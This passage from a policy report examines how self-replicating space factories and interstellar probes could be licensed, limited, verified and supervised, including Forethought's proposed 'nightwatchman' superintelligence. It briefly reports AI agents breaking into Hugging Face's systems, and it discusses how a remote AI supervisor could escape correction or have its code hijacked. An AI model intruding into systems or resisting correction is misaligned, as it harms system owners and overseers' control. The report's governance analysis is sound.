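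Depending on one launch company also weakens a government's position. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) quotes researcher Alessio Terzi's warning that governments "depend on companies they cannot command", and suggests that the United States use its purchasing power to write conditions into space contracts. Those conditions concern competition and access to data, but a government could add one on self-replication. According to Reuters' *SpaceX's satellite ambitions squeeze out rivals reliant on its rockets*, SpaceX increasingly reserves launches for its own satellites. If it also built a seed, no outside launch company could question the payload.

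Tracking of spacecraft is much better near Earth than farther away. Albon (2026) reports in *Space Force Picks Six Companies for Commercial Reserve Fleet* that the US Space Force has chosen six commercial tracking firms for a new reserve, but most commercial tracking covers satellites orbiting Earth. In January 2025 the Minor Planet Center, which catalogues asteroids, mistakenly listed the Tesla car that SpaceX launched in 2018 as a new asteroid, then withdrew the listing a day later.

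Heat would reveal a factory only late in its growth. The NASA team's lunar design uses 1.7 megawatts, while an asteroid one kilometre across absorbs roughly a gigawatt of sunlight, about 600 times as much, and gives it off as heat. A factory of that type on such an asteroid would have to double nine times before it gave off as much heat as the asteroid, which would take about 18 years once it was running.

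### What the United States asks before a launch

A US company may need licences from three agencies, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *Department of Commerce Proposal Responding to Executive Order 14335 Section 5* (2026). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses launches and re-entries, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses radio use and sets rules on debris, and the Office of Space Commerce licenses remote sensing. None of them clearly has authority over manufacturing or mining in space.

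The FAA's payload review comes closest to a check on replication. The agency can block a launch if the payload would jeopardize public safety or U.S. national security, foreign policy or international obligations. The FAA asks what the payload contains and what it will do during its life. An honest applicant would have to disclose that the probe copies itself, but the FAA has no specific question about replication and no standard for judging it.

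This gap also matters internationally, because the Outer Space Treaty requires governments to authorise and supervise companies in space. SpacePolicyOnline's *Department of Commerce Takes Step Towards Mission Authorization* (2026) reports that several Congresses and administrations have failed to agree on a system for activities that existing law does not cover. In August 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose one. The resulting "Space Commerce Certification" is voluntary, according to Morgan Lewis' *OSC Moves Ahead with Certification Framework for Novel Commercial Space Missions* (2026).

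Under the March 2026 proposal, the Commerce Department would decide within 120 days, or 180 if agencies disagreed. It would have to approve a mission unless one of four grounds for refusal applied:

- The applicant is unlikely to keep its commitments, or unable to.
- The mission could harm national security.
- It could breach international obligations or damage foreign relations.
- It could cause unacceptable danger to the public or to other space operations.

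The last three apply only if conditions on the certificate could not solve the problem. They are broad enough to cover a dangerous replicator, but the burden of proof would fall on the objecting agency. It would have to show that the risk was "specific and compelling", that its proposed condition would work, that the government had no existing way to deal with the risk, and that nothing less restrictive would be enough. It would have 30 days, with up to two 30-day extensions. Yet showing that Ellery's lunar fleet had a reliable copying limit could take hundreds of millions of test replications. Neither side could settle such a question in 90 days, and the proposal favours approval when the question is unsettled.

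Under the proposal, a company's application would have to describe the spacecraft, say where and when it will operate and when operations will end, and include a promise to report material changes. The list of required contents does not mention replication. One application could cover several space objects if the company can anticipate their activities. That rule would allow ten planned copies but not an open-ended line of descendants, for which the operator could hardly give an end date.

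After launch, the government would rely mainly on light reporting, such as periodic statements from the operator that it is complying. It could revoke the certificate if the operator broke its commitments, but revocation wouldn't stop a machine already on an asteroid. Missions that the US government owns and operates wouldn't need a certificate.

The scheme is still a trial. The office received nearly 40 applications, some for missions deep in the solar system, and chose four companies on 12 November 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *Space Commerce Office Picks 4 Firms for Certification Pilot* (2026). According to Mondaq's *Office Of Space Commerce Opens Pilot For Novel Space Mission Authorizations* (2026), certificates from the trial have no direct legal effect. Freeman's *Cleared for Launch* (2026) adds that the process appears to bypass the normal procedure for making federal rules,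 which could leave it open to challenge.

The application form is easier to change than the law. The Office of Space Commerce has published a first version of the form for public comment, according to its *Space Commerce Certification* page, so anyone can ask it to add an explicit question about replication. Such screening will become more important as launches increase. Mondaq reports that the US now aims for its launch sites to handle over 1,000 launches and re-entries a year by 2030.

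### What the European Union asks

The European Union has no common launch licence, so member countries apply their own space laws, if they have any. France, which has Europe's main spaceport in French Guiana, requires authorisation both to launch an object and to control it in space. Luxembourg requires approval for missions that use space resources, and applicants must submit a risk assessment. European regulators seem most likely to consider replication when they review that assessment.

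The European Commission proposed an EU Space Act in June 2025, to apply from 2030. The European Parliament and the member governments must approve a text before it becomes law. The proposal would set common rules on debris, collisions, cybersecurity and environmental impact, including for foreign operators that sell space services in the EU. Most of the rules concern satellites orbiting the Earth, and none depends on whether a spacecraft can copy itself.

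Regulators would do better to ask how many copies the machine and its descendants could make without further deliveries from Earth than to ask only whether it can replicate. A company could truthfully answer "no" to the yes-or-no question for a factory that makes 99% of its own mass. The question about copies would fit the American form, a French authorisation or a Luxembourg risk assessment.

### How much does going first matter?

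Licensing is harder if governments believe that the first country to build self-replicating industry in space will dominate the rest. That contest could be decided at three stages. First, one country or company might gain a lasting lead on Earth through advanced AI or automated factories. If nobody did, they would next compete for the Sun's energy, which machines could capture with collectors made from asteroids. The last stage would be a race to other stars, and whoever controlled most of the Sun's output could probably help or block everyone else's departure. The competition for solar energy therefore gives governments the strongest reason to hurry into space.

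*How to Make the Future Better* argues that unclaimed resources in the solar system could turn a temporary technological lead into permanent superiority. The Sun produces about a billion times as much energy as reaches Earth, so the leader could outgrow its rivals without fighting them. *ForeWord* lists more immediate advantages, including scarce orbital slots, more chances to improve designs, and material that need not be launched from Earth. *Space Futures and Governance Workshop 2024* (Miller 2024) reports an argument by Jonas Vollmer of Polaris Ventures that early settlements would be hard to change later, which gives people with strong views about the future another reason to hurry.

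The value of a head start depends mainly on doubling time. If two fleets start with equal seeds and double every T years, and one starts L years earlier, the leader stays ahead by a factor of

2^(L/T)

until it runs short of something. With a four-year lead and yearly doubling, the factor is 16, so the follower would need a seed 16 times as large to draw level. If both fleets doubled every two years, the factor would be 4. With the 53.7-year doubling time of Freitas's seed, it would be only 1.05, and there would be little reason to rush.

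Secrecy would make a head start more valuable because rivals would respond later. A company could present its growing fleet as an ordinary mining business, and collectors on the far side of the Sun would be hard to see from Earth. But building the first working seed in secret would be much harder than hiding its descendants. Separate companies and laboratories now work on each manufacturing step, and combining them could take a programme on the scale of Apollo, whose hiring, purchases, test flights and failures would be visible.

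A young space industry would also probably not outweigh power on Earth. The world makes about 1.9 billion tonnes of steel a year. A 100-tonne seed that doubled every two years would need about 24 doublings, or nearly 50 years, to reach that mass. The same robots could also expand factories on Earth, which would start far larger. Energy in space is of limited use on Earth until someone can send it down or turn it into a weapon.

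Rivals could also intervene. Parrack and Davidson discuss whether the United States could shut others out of space, and how those others might respond with jamming, hacking, ground-based lasers or attacks on launch sites. Parrack expects the United States to build the means to exclude rivals but refrain from using them. A space industry that still needed chips and rockets from Earth would be especially vulnerable to such attacks. The dangerous period would begin when it no longer needed them, and rivals would probably have years of warning.

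### Could rivals agree on limits?

China and Russia have declined to sign the Artemis Accords and are planning their own lunar programme. An article in The Space Review says America's rivals would never accept a shared framework that respects freedom and innovation, and recommends developing the rules through domestic law instead. A reader's comment on *Space governance problem profile* also describes US policy as a more practical target than broad UN agreements, because the United States is so dominant in space.

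Domestic law would be quicker, but it would not bind rival countries. Other countries might still copy it. Antonino Salmeri of the Lunar Policy Platform told the 2024 workshop that space rules can develop through UN bodies, smaller groups of cooperating countries, or processes that include companies and other non-governmental groups. A limit on replication could begin with the few countries that have large rockets, since they could block most seed launches without waiting for the rest.

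Rivals have also agreed on limits before an industry existed. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to ban nuclear weapons from orbit in 1967, during the Cold War. In 1991 the countries that govern Antarctica agreed to ban mining there, before anyone could do it profitably. Both agreements were easier to reach because no existing business had to close.

Forethought's essay gives another reason for hope. Explosive growth could threaten those already in power, so leaders in both Washington and Beijing might prefer to slow it down. The essay compares this to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each side would gain from breaking an agreement once but both do better if they keep cooperating. This reasoning works only if cheating can be detected and doesn't give the cheater a decisive lead. With a two-year doubling time, a country could discover a breach and respond, but with a one-week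 doubling time, the cheater might already be too far ahead.

AI policy in 2026 shows how far rivals will restrain themselves when they see a danger. In July, AI agents built by OpenAI broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called for placing outside evaluators in AI companies, coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reports that Anthropic unilaterally committed to outside evaluators and that OpenAI promised to match it. No company made a similar commitment to a slower pace.

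Governments have been more cautious. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The next exchange was due by November, but the two sides had not agreed to any limits. Talks on limiting replication would probably be harder to start, because no incident has made the danger concrete, though they might be easier to conclude, because no company yet earns money from the machines.

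### How could anyone verify a ban?

Limits on AI training and limits on replication would need different inspections. Inspectors can find the data centre used for a large training run by its power use and visit it within days, but they cannot see what the model is learning, and the finished model can be copied in hours. A replicating factory takes longer to copy itself and is easier to see, but it may be months or years away by spacecraft.

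Inspectors could start by comparing the mass of equipment on site with the mass delivered. If a company had landed 100 tonnes of equipment on the Moon and inspectors found 200 tonnes, the factory must have made the other 100. This would prove that the factory could manufacture on a large scale, but not that it could copy all of itself. A factory that still needed imported chips might look almost identical to one that did not.

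The frequency of inspections also matters. A fleet that doubles every two years grows by about 41% between yearly visits. If inspectors could reach an asteroid only every five years, the fleet would be almost six times as large at each visit as at the previous one. A country caught breaking a limit on AI training can usually switch the computers off, but a country that releases a replicator may be unable to stop it even if it wants to.

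Inspections would therefore be more useful before launch than after. Inspectors could examine the payload at the launch site, though companies and armed forces would object to revealing their secrets. Even a thorough inspection could miss the instructions for replication, because an operator could radio them to a flexible factory after it landed. Verifying a ban on replication would then involve much the same software problem as verifying limits on AI.

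### A ban, a licence or a moratorium?

| Rule | What it would prevent | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent ban on replicating machines | All releases, if every country complied | Loss of useful factories on the Moon and asteroids | Hard to define, and one country outside it could undo it |
| Licence with limits on closure or copies | Open-ended growth | Testing, inspection and some continued imports | Operators might improve closure after launch |
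| Temporary moratorium on full closure | Releases before tests and rules are ready | Delay | Could end too early or take effect too late |

A ban would have to define replication. Banning every machine that makes some of its own parts would stop useful lunar industry and perhaps even 3D printers, but banning only machines with full closure would allow a factory with 99% closure and a large stock of chips. The present treaties don't settle the matter. At the 2024 workshop, Chris Johnson of the Secure World Foundation asked whether activities that space law does not prohibit are permitted. If they are, a country can build replicators today as long as it meets its existing duties.

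A licence could instead limit the number of possible copies by capping the supply of imported parts. A 100-tonne factory with 95% closure needs 5 tonnes of imported parts for each copy, so 50 tonnes would be enough for ten. If its operator later raised closure to 99%, the same stock would be enough for 50. A regulator should therefore set the cap using the highest closure the factory might reach, or require approval for every improvement. The rule would restrict factories near Earth very little, because they would probably import the last few per cent of each copy anyway. It would restrict factories on distant asteroids much more, and it would rule out replication at other stars.

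Refundable deposits could support such a licence. Harriet Brettle of the Keck Institute for Space Studies proposed to the workshop that satellite operators pay a deposit and get it back after removing their satellites from orbit. A replicator's operator could pay one deposit for each permitted copy and recover it when that copy shut down. This would reward operators whose shutdown systems worked, though no realistic deposit could cover an unlimited number of copies.

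A moratorium would give states more time. Forethought's essay suggests restrictions that begin only after an agreed event, such as the space economy reaching 1% of the size of Earth's. That trigger may come too late for replicators. If the space economy doubled every year and Earth's stayed the same size, the space economy would grow from 1% of Earth's to equal it in under seven years. The trigger might also miss machines whose output nobody sells. A technical trigger would work better, such as the first factory to make all its own parts from soil and ore, which is phase D of the NASA team's programme. But the rule would still need to take effect before the machine left its test site.

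The essay also recommends agreements that expire unless their members renew them. Its example is Intelsat, the international satellite network, which began under interim agreements. Members began negotiating permanent agreements five years later, and those took effect four years after that. Starting with temporary agreements helped persuade other countries to join. A 20-year moratorium on full closure, with an exception for supervised tests, could attract countries that would reject a permanent ban. However, a rival might spend those years preparing to launch on the day the moratorium ended.

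A licence for partly closed factories would work well alongside a moratorium on fully closed ones. Companies could still build on the Moon with imported chips, and regulators would learn from those companies' failures. The moratorium would have almost no downside at present, since nobody can build the factories it would forbid. But according to Forethought's essay, the relevant governments and companies do not seriously discuss such rules, presumably because they think very rapid expansion into space is extremely unlikely within 10 to 30 years.

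## Could probes be governed after they leave the solar system?

A launch licence works because the government that issued it can punish a company for breaking it, but the threat of punishment would do little to restrain a settlement at another star. Suppose a self-replicating probe founds a settlement 10 light-years away, with or without people, and the settlement breaks a rule that its founders accepted. As with a runaway probe, news of the breach would take 10 years to reach Earth, and a force sent at a tenth of the speed of light would take another 100 years to arrive. If the settlement's industry doubled every two years and supplies lasted, it could double 55 times before the force arrived, enough for Freitas's seed to outweigh the asteroid belt.

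Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) applies the same reasoning to whole galaxies, where the news alone could take millions of years to arrive. Neighbouring settlements would also have little reason to commit resources to a distant war, and would probably prefer to strengthen their own defences. A footnote credits Kevin Kohler with the observation that empires have held together with communication delays of up to about three months, the time a ship once took to sail from England to Australia. A radio message to the nearest star takes about 17 times as long.

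### What if defenders usually win?

Even a force that arrived might lose, because space may be "defence dominant", meaning that a settled star system can hold off attackers from outside. Lukas Finnveden, who co-wrote *AGI and Lock-In*, argues for this in a comment on Jordan Stone's *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025). To destroy something far away, an attacker must concentrate energy on a very small spot, and the target can dodge by moving unpredictably. From 10 light-years away, the attacker sees the target as it was 10 years ago, and a laser beam takes another 10 years to get there. If a space habitat changed its speed by just one metre per second in the meantime, the beam could miss by hundreds of thousands of kilometres. However, a planet can't dodge like this, and Finnveden says he is not very confident in his conclusion.

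Sandberg (2018) assumes in *Space races* that nobody can profitably seize a claimed star system. The owners could destroy their resources instead of surrendering them, so an invader would use up resources fighting and gain nothing. This would deter conquest for profit, but not an attacker who wanted to destroy the settlement.

Stone expects attackers to win, arguing that nuclear weapons could destroy any country within an hour, even though countries take centuries to build. Stone also argues that a self-replicating probe could study a system's defences and redesign itself to beat them.

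If defenders have the advantage, peaceful settlements are safe from their neighbours, but so are settlements that torture their inhabitants. Avi Parrack long opposed strong government in space, partly for fear of tyranny. In another comment on Stone's post, Parrack is more open to such a government because outsiders might have a just cause for war but no way to win.

### Burning the cosmic commons

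Forethought argues that preventing three kinds of harm would require common rules even if every settlement could defend itself: a wasteful race for resources, weapons or accidents that could reach every settlement, and enormous suffering that outsiders could not stop.

The economist Robin Hanson modelled the race. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, assumes that nobody can enforce property rights in unclaimed star systems, so each one belongs to whoever arrives first. If colonists differ in their values and spread for long enough, the fastest ones come to dominate the frontier. In simplified form, they maximise their average speed, x/T, subject to

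R / (C × A) ≥ 1.

Here x is the distance between stops and T is the time between generations. R is what a colony can spend on probes, C is the cost of each probe, and A is the number of probes the colony must launch for one to survive the trip.

Suppose one colony has the resources to build 1,000 probes and a tenth survive, giving it 100 daughter colonies. A rival launches sooner, using faster probes that each take more resources to build. It can build only 100 and loses 99, but the survivor reaches the next star first. As long as frontier colonies have more than one surviving descendant on average, some lineage can give up growth for speed and pull ahead. The race therefore continues until each frontier colony puts all the resources it can into probes and only one probe survives.

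In Hanson's model, most colonists would hurry on towards the frontier, leaving large regions nearly empty and vast resources unused. They would mainly consume whatever supports fast growth.

Sandberg points out that this kind of selection needs many generations, and that probes travelling directly to distant galaxies would go through only a few. But two rivals starting from the same place could still waste a great deal on speed. If a civilisation could turn matter into energy perfectly, and made a fraction f of its matter into probes while using the rest to launch them, their speed would be

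v = c × √(1 − f²).

If a civilisation uses half the matter for probes, they can travel at 0.87c. If it uses a tenth, they can travel at 0.995c, which is 15% faster but means four-fifths fewer probes. Forethought says it is unclear how much waste a real race would cause. Hanson (2008) wrote that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

### Would interstellar travel doom the future?

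Vacuum decay is the usual example of an accident that could reach every settlement. Empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state. If it isn't, some event might tip one spot into a lower state, and the change would spread at the speed of light, destroying all matter in its path. According to Forethought, Binder puts the chance that anyone could ever trigger this deliberately at about 25%.

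Stone argues that dangers like this would probably end any civilisation that spread across the Galaxy, where "probably" means just over 50%. Settling many stars protects against local disasters such as asteroid impacts, but it also creates more places where a galaxy-wide disaster could start. If each of N independent settlements has a chance p of starting one in a century, the chance of at least one after t centuries is

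P = 1 − (1 − p)^(Nt).

With 100 billion settlements and p at one in a billion, about 100 such events would be expected per century, but the count would stop at the first. The table shows Stone's personal estimates.

| Threat | Chance that it is possible | Chance that it would end a galactic civilisation | Depends on speculative physics? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-replicating machines | 100% | 75% | No |
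| Superintelligence | 100% | 80% | No |
| Conflict with aliens | 75% | 90% | No |
| Social collapse or loss of values | 10% | 100% | No |
| Vacuum decay | 50% | 100% | Yes |
| Strange matter that converts ordinary matter | 20% | 80% | Yes |
| Decay of subatomic particles | 10% | 100% | Yes |
| Changes to the constants of physics | 10% | 100% | Yes |
| Interaction with other universes | 10% | 100% | Yes |
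| Time travel | 10% | 50% | Yes |

Stone says a conservative figure for the speculative physics would be closer to 1% than 10%, but also guesses that the list contains less than half of the real threats. If the six physical threats are independent, Stone's figures give a 71% chance that at least one is both possible and fatal. The chance falls to about 28%, nearly all from vacuum decay, if we use Binder's 25% for vacuum decay and assume a 1% chance that each of the others is possible.

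Finnveden questions Stone's 50% estimate for vacuum decay because it comes from a survey about whether the process is possible at all. In the same survey, the estimated chance that anyone could cause it was much lower. Stone replies that a sufficiently advanced civilisation could do anything physics allows. Finnveden counters that physicists can describe a black hole heavier than the observable universe, but nobody could collect the material to make one.

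The machine threats don't need new physics, but they are fatal only if attackers can overwhelm defenders. Finnveden thinks an advanced civilisation could find and destroy weapons built by hostile replicators before there were too many.

Another commenter, Michael St Jules, objects that Stone treats the risks as more independent than they are. If vacuum decay is impossible, 100 billion settlements could try forever to cause it and never succeed. The total chance of a disaster can therefore never exceed the chance that it is possible. Stone accepts this but doubts that a civilisation could ever tell an impossible disaster from a very unlikely one.

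The philosopher Toby Ord agrees that more settlements can mean more risk. In a simple model, he supposes that each planet has a 10% chance per century of destroying itself and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying all the others too. Survivors can resettle lost planets. For a small number of planets n, the risk of losing everything in a century is roughly

0.1^n + n / 1,000,000.

The risk is about 10% with one planet and 1% with two. It is lowest with six, at seven in a million, then rises to 63% with a million planets. Ord's numbers are arbitrary, but they show that a few settlements could be safer than one or a million. To keep the galaxy-wide risk at 1% per century with 100 billion settlements, each settlement's contribution to that risk would have to be about one in 10 trillion.

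Ord and Finnveden both see ways to reduce the danger. Ord has long thought that humanity would want to bind its settlements to a common constitution, and suggests that most settlements could lack the technology to cause a galaxy-wide disaster. Finnveden expects very capable AI to arrive well before interstellar settlement, leaving time to find solutions. A commenter, Buck, suggests sending AI monitors with the settlers to enforce the law.

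Stone argues that settlement would be safe only if a governing system travelled with or ahead of the settlers and nobody could overthrow or avoid it. The system would need to know every way disaster could happen, watch for all of them, and have the power to intervene. It would also have to deal with any alien civilisations it met. Stone compares these powers to God's and wants a ban on interstellar travel until someone has solved the problem.

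### A nightwatchman on every probe

Forethought's August 2026 proposal would use a supervising superintelligence to try to meet most of these conditions. The superintelligence is named after the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", whose only functions are to protect property, enforce contracts and defend its citizens.

The immediate source of the nightwatchman idea is a supplement on space governance to AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario meant as a recommendation rather than a prediction. As Rodriguez and Cox summarise it, the United States and China agree on a verified ban on runaway AI development, which delays superintelligence until 2040. The supplement mentions the nightwatchman only in passing, as a way to stop colonies from seizing resources that belong to others. Forethought extends the nightwatchman's role to preventing astronomical suffering and the destruction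 of the universe, and credits Parrack and others with earlier versions of the idea.

The proposal would work as follows:

1. Before any fast replicating probe leaves, people agree on a short code of prohibitions and on the nightwatchman's design. This may mean delaying the first launches.
2. Every departing probe carries a nightwatchman. Forethought would exempt probes that travel very slowly or cannot replicate.
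3. At the destination, the nightwatchman stays powerful enough to defeat any challenge. It monitors new industry, and makes sure that any new superintelligence either shares its aims or cannot interfere with it.
4. It blocks prohibited activities and checks how the inhabitants use computers and other resources. Otherwise, they govern themselves.
5. It lets another probe leave only with a copy of the nightwatchman on board, and only within agreed limits on racing.
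6. It accepts changes to its code from legitimate authorities, such as a new prohibition that everyone has voted for or a warning about a newly discovered danger.

Inhabitants of different star systems could also ask their nightwatchmen to enforce contracts they make with each other. Forethought is less sure whether nightwatchmen should collect taxes for shared projects such as research or defence against aliens.

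The fifth step addresses Hanson's race, in which frontier colonists burn resources because the first to arrive becomes the owner. If a nightwatchman on every probe rejected claims made by breaking the rules, colonists would have less to gain from arriving first. The scheme fails if even one fast line of probes escapes this control, since that line would then lead the race unrestrained.

### Who could correct the supervisor?

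A supervisor on site would solve part of the recall problem. It could stop a factory as soon as the factory exceeded its copying limit, without waiting years for an order from Earth. If 1% of the machines ignored a recall order, the supervisor could destroy them before they rebuilt the population.

But people might need to correct or recall the nightwatchman, and nothing in its settlement would be strong enough to make it obey. It would have to accept correction from authorities many light-years away while resisting everyone nearby. Anyone who stole the secret key that authenticated the authorities' orders might be able to rewrite the code in every settlement. Each nightwatchman would also have to pass its willingness to accept correction on to its copies, which Soares and colleagues' indifferent agent had no reason to do.

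Legitimate changes would be slow as well. If every settlement in the Galaxy voted and officials counted the votes near the centre, collecting them would take about 50,000 years and announcing the result another 50,000. A settlement might have changed greatly by then. Forethought notes that the expansion of the universe will eventually put the most distant settlements out of reach of any message. After that, nobody could correct a nightwatchman there.

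Each settlement would also have to make the chips that run the next copy of the nightwatchman. The inhabitants might tamper with these chips, so the nightwatchman would have to supervise the factory that makes them especially closely.

### The objections Forethought accepts

Forethought concedes that its plan could make a bad code permanent. If the code is too broad or too hard to change, it could block moral and social progress. If it is too narrow or too easy to change, people will find ways around it or rewrite it for their own ends. Forethought wants people to settle the final version only after long reflection. It doesn't say in detail who should decide or how, though the supplement discusses some voting and market mechanisms.

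A flaw in the design would also affect every settlement that used it. Suppose each design has a 1% chance of a fatal flaw. If every settlement uses the same design, there is a 1% chance that all of them are unprotected. If ten independent designs are shared among the settlements, the chance that all ten are flawed is negligible, but the chance that at least one is flawed rises to almost 10%. Ten designs would therefore be better for limiting suffering, which stays where it starts, but a single design would be better against vacuum decay, because one failure could destroy everyone.

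Designers could put several different nightwatchmen in each settlement and require all of them to approve a launch. But one faulty nightwatchman could then block every launch, and a powerful one might overpower the rest.

Forethought thinks a nightwatchman might need to monitor every large industrial facility in its system, which some people would find incompatible with freedom or privacy. It suggests that nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once distant galaxies can no longer affect one another, though that would leave nobody to prevent suffering. In another reply to Stone, Jacob Watts proposes a weaker monitor that deletes everything irrelevant and alerts others to danger instead of acting itself. Stone doubts that help would arrive in time to stop someone from triggering vacuum decay.

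The proposal depends on guarantees that no current AI system offers. Forethought asks for "100% reliability", meaning far less than one expected failure over the entire future. For 100 billion settlements to have at most a 1% chance of any failure, each nightwatchman's lifetime risk of failure must be at most about one in 10 trillion. Showing this by testing would take about 30 trillion trials without a failure.

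Forethought hopes that backups, error correction and formally verified software will provide the assurance instead. Formal verification proves that a program meets its specification, and could plausibly prove that a launch controller never opens a gate without a valid signature. But nobody has a precise specification of astronomical suffering, and a nightwatchman built on a wrong definition could run reliably and still do great harm. Forethought says it would probably oppose its own plan without strong guarantees that the nightwatchman would enforce only the narrow code, a condition that rules the plan out at present.

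### Waiting, simpler probes or self-government

People could delay interstellar launches without superintelligence, and the delay would give them time to learn whether vacuum decay is possible and whether anyone can build a trustworthy nightwatchman. Forethought's earlier essay proposing temporary agreements also recommends delaying decisions about space governance. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* is less optimistic about delay, because companies and governments have strong reasons to go ahead and a long pause may need more international agreement than is feasible. It suggests deciding some rules early instead, such as how to allocate property and restrict weapons.

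Waiting can also suit the people who want to win the race. According to Sandberg, a delay of d years is worthwhile for a journey of L light-years if it raises the speed from v1 to v2 and

d < L × (1/v1 − 1/v2),

with speeds as fractions of the speed of light. For a star 10 light-years away, a probe travelling at 0.1c could leave up to 900 years after one travelling at 0.01c and still arrive first. Two equally matched groups might therefore both wait until their technology stopped improving. A weaker group would lose that contest, so it would have a reason to launch early and in secret.

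Forethought would exempt very slow probes because a supervisor could overtake them. A probe travelling at half the speed of light would be much harder to catch, and the settlement it founded might defeat a supervisor that arrived later.

Non-replicating probes would avoid most of the danger. They would be enough to study the nearest stars, since Valdes and Freitas found that replication is worthwhile only in larger searches. Stone also suggests sending probes only to collect resources, while civilisation stays in the solar system and expands in digital worlds. Earth could supply the collectors on a small scale, but a fleet that harvested the whole Galaxy would almost certainly have to replicate, and would then need the same controls as any other self-replicating probe. Bringing the material home would also take a lot of energy. Accelerating one tonne to 0.1c takes about 4.5 × 10^17 joules,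 not counting braking or engine losses.

Leaving settlements to govern themselves would preserve the most freedom and avoid giving one AI design power over everyone. It could work if defenders usually win, no settlement can cause a galaxy-wide disaster, and people accept that some settlements may treat their inhabitants terribly. The last condition is the hardest to accept because Forethought expects settlements to drift apart culturally, and with billions of them, even a small chance of cruelty in each would make cruelty nearly certain somewhere.

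Letting probes govern themselves is also the hardest of these choices to reverse. People could end a delay whenever they had better safeguards, or switch to replicating probes after centuries of sending simpler ones. But if fast replicating probes left without a supervisor, nobody could be sure of adding one later.
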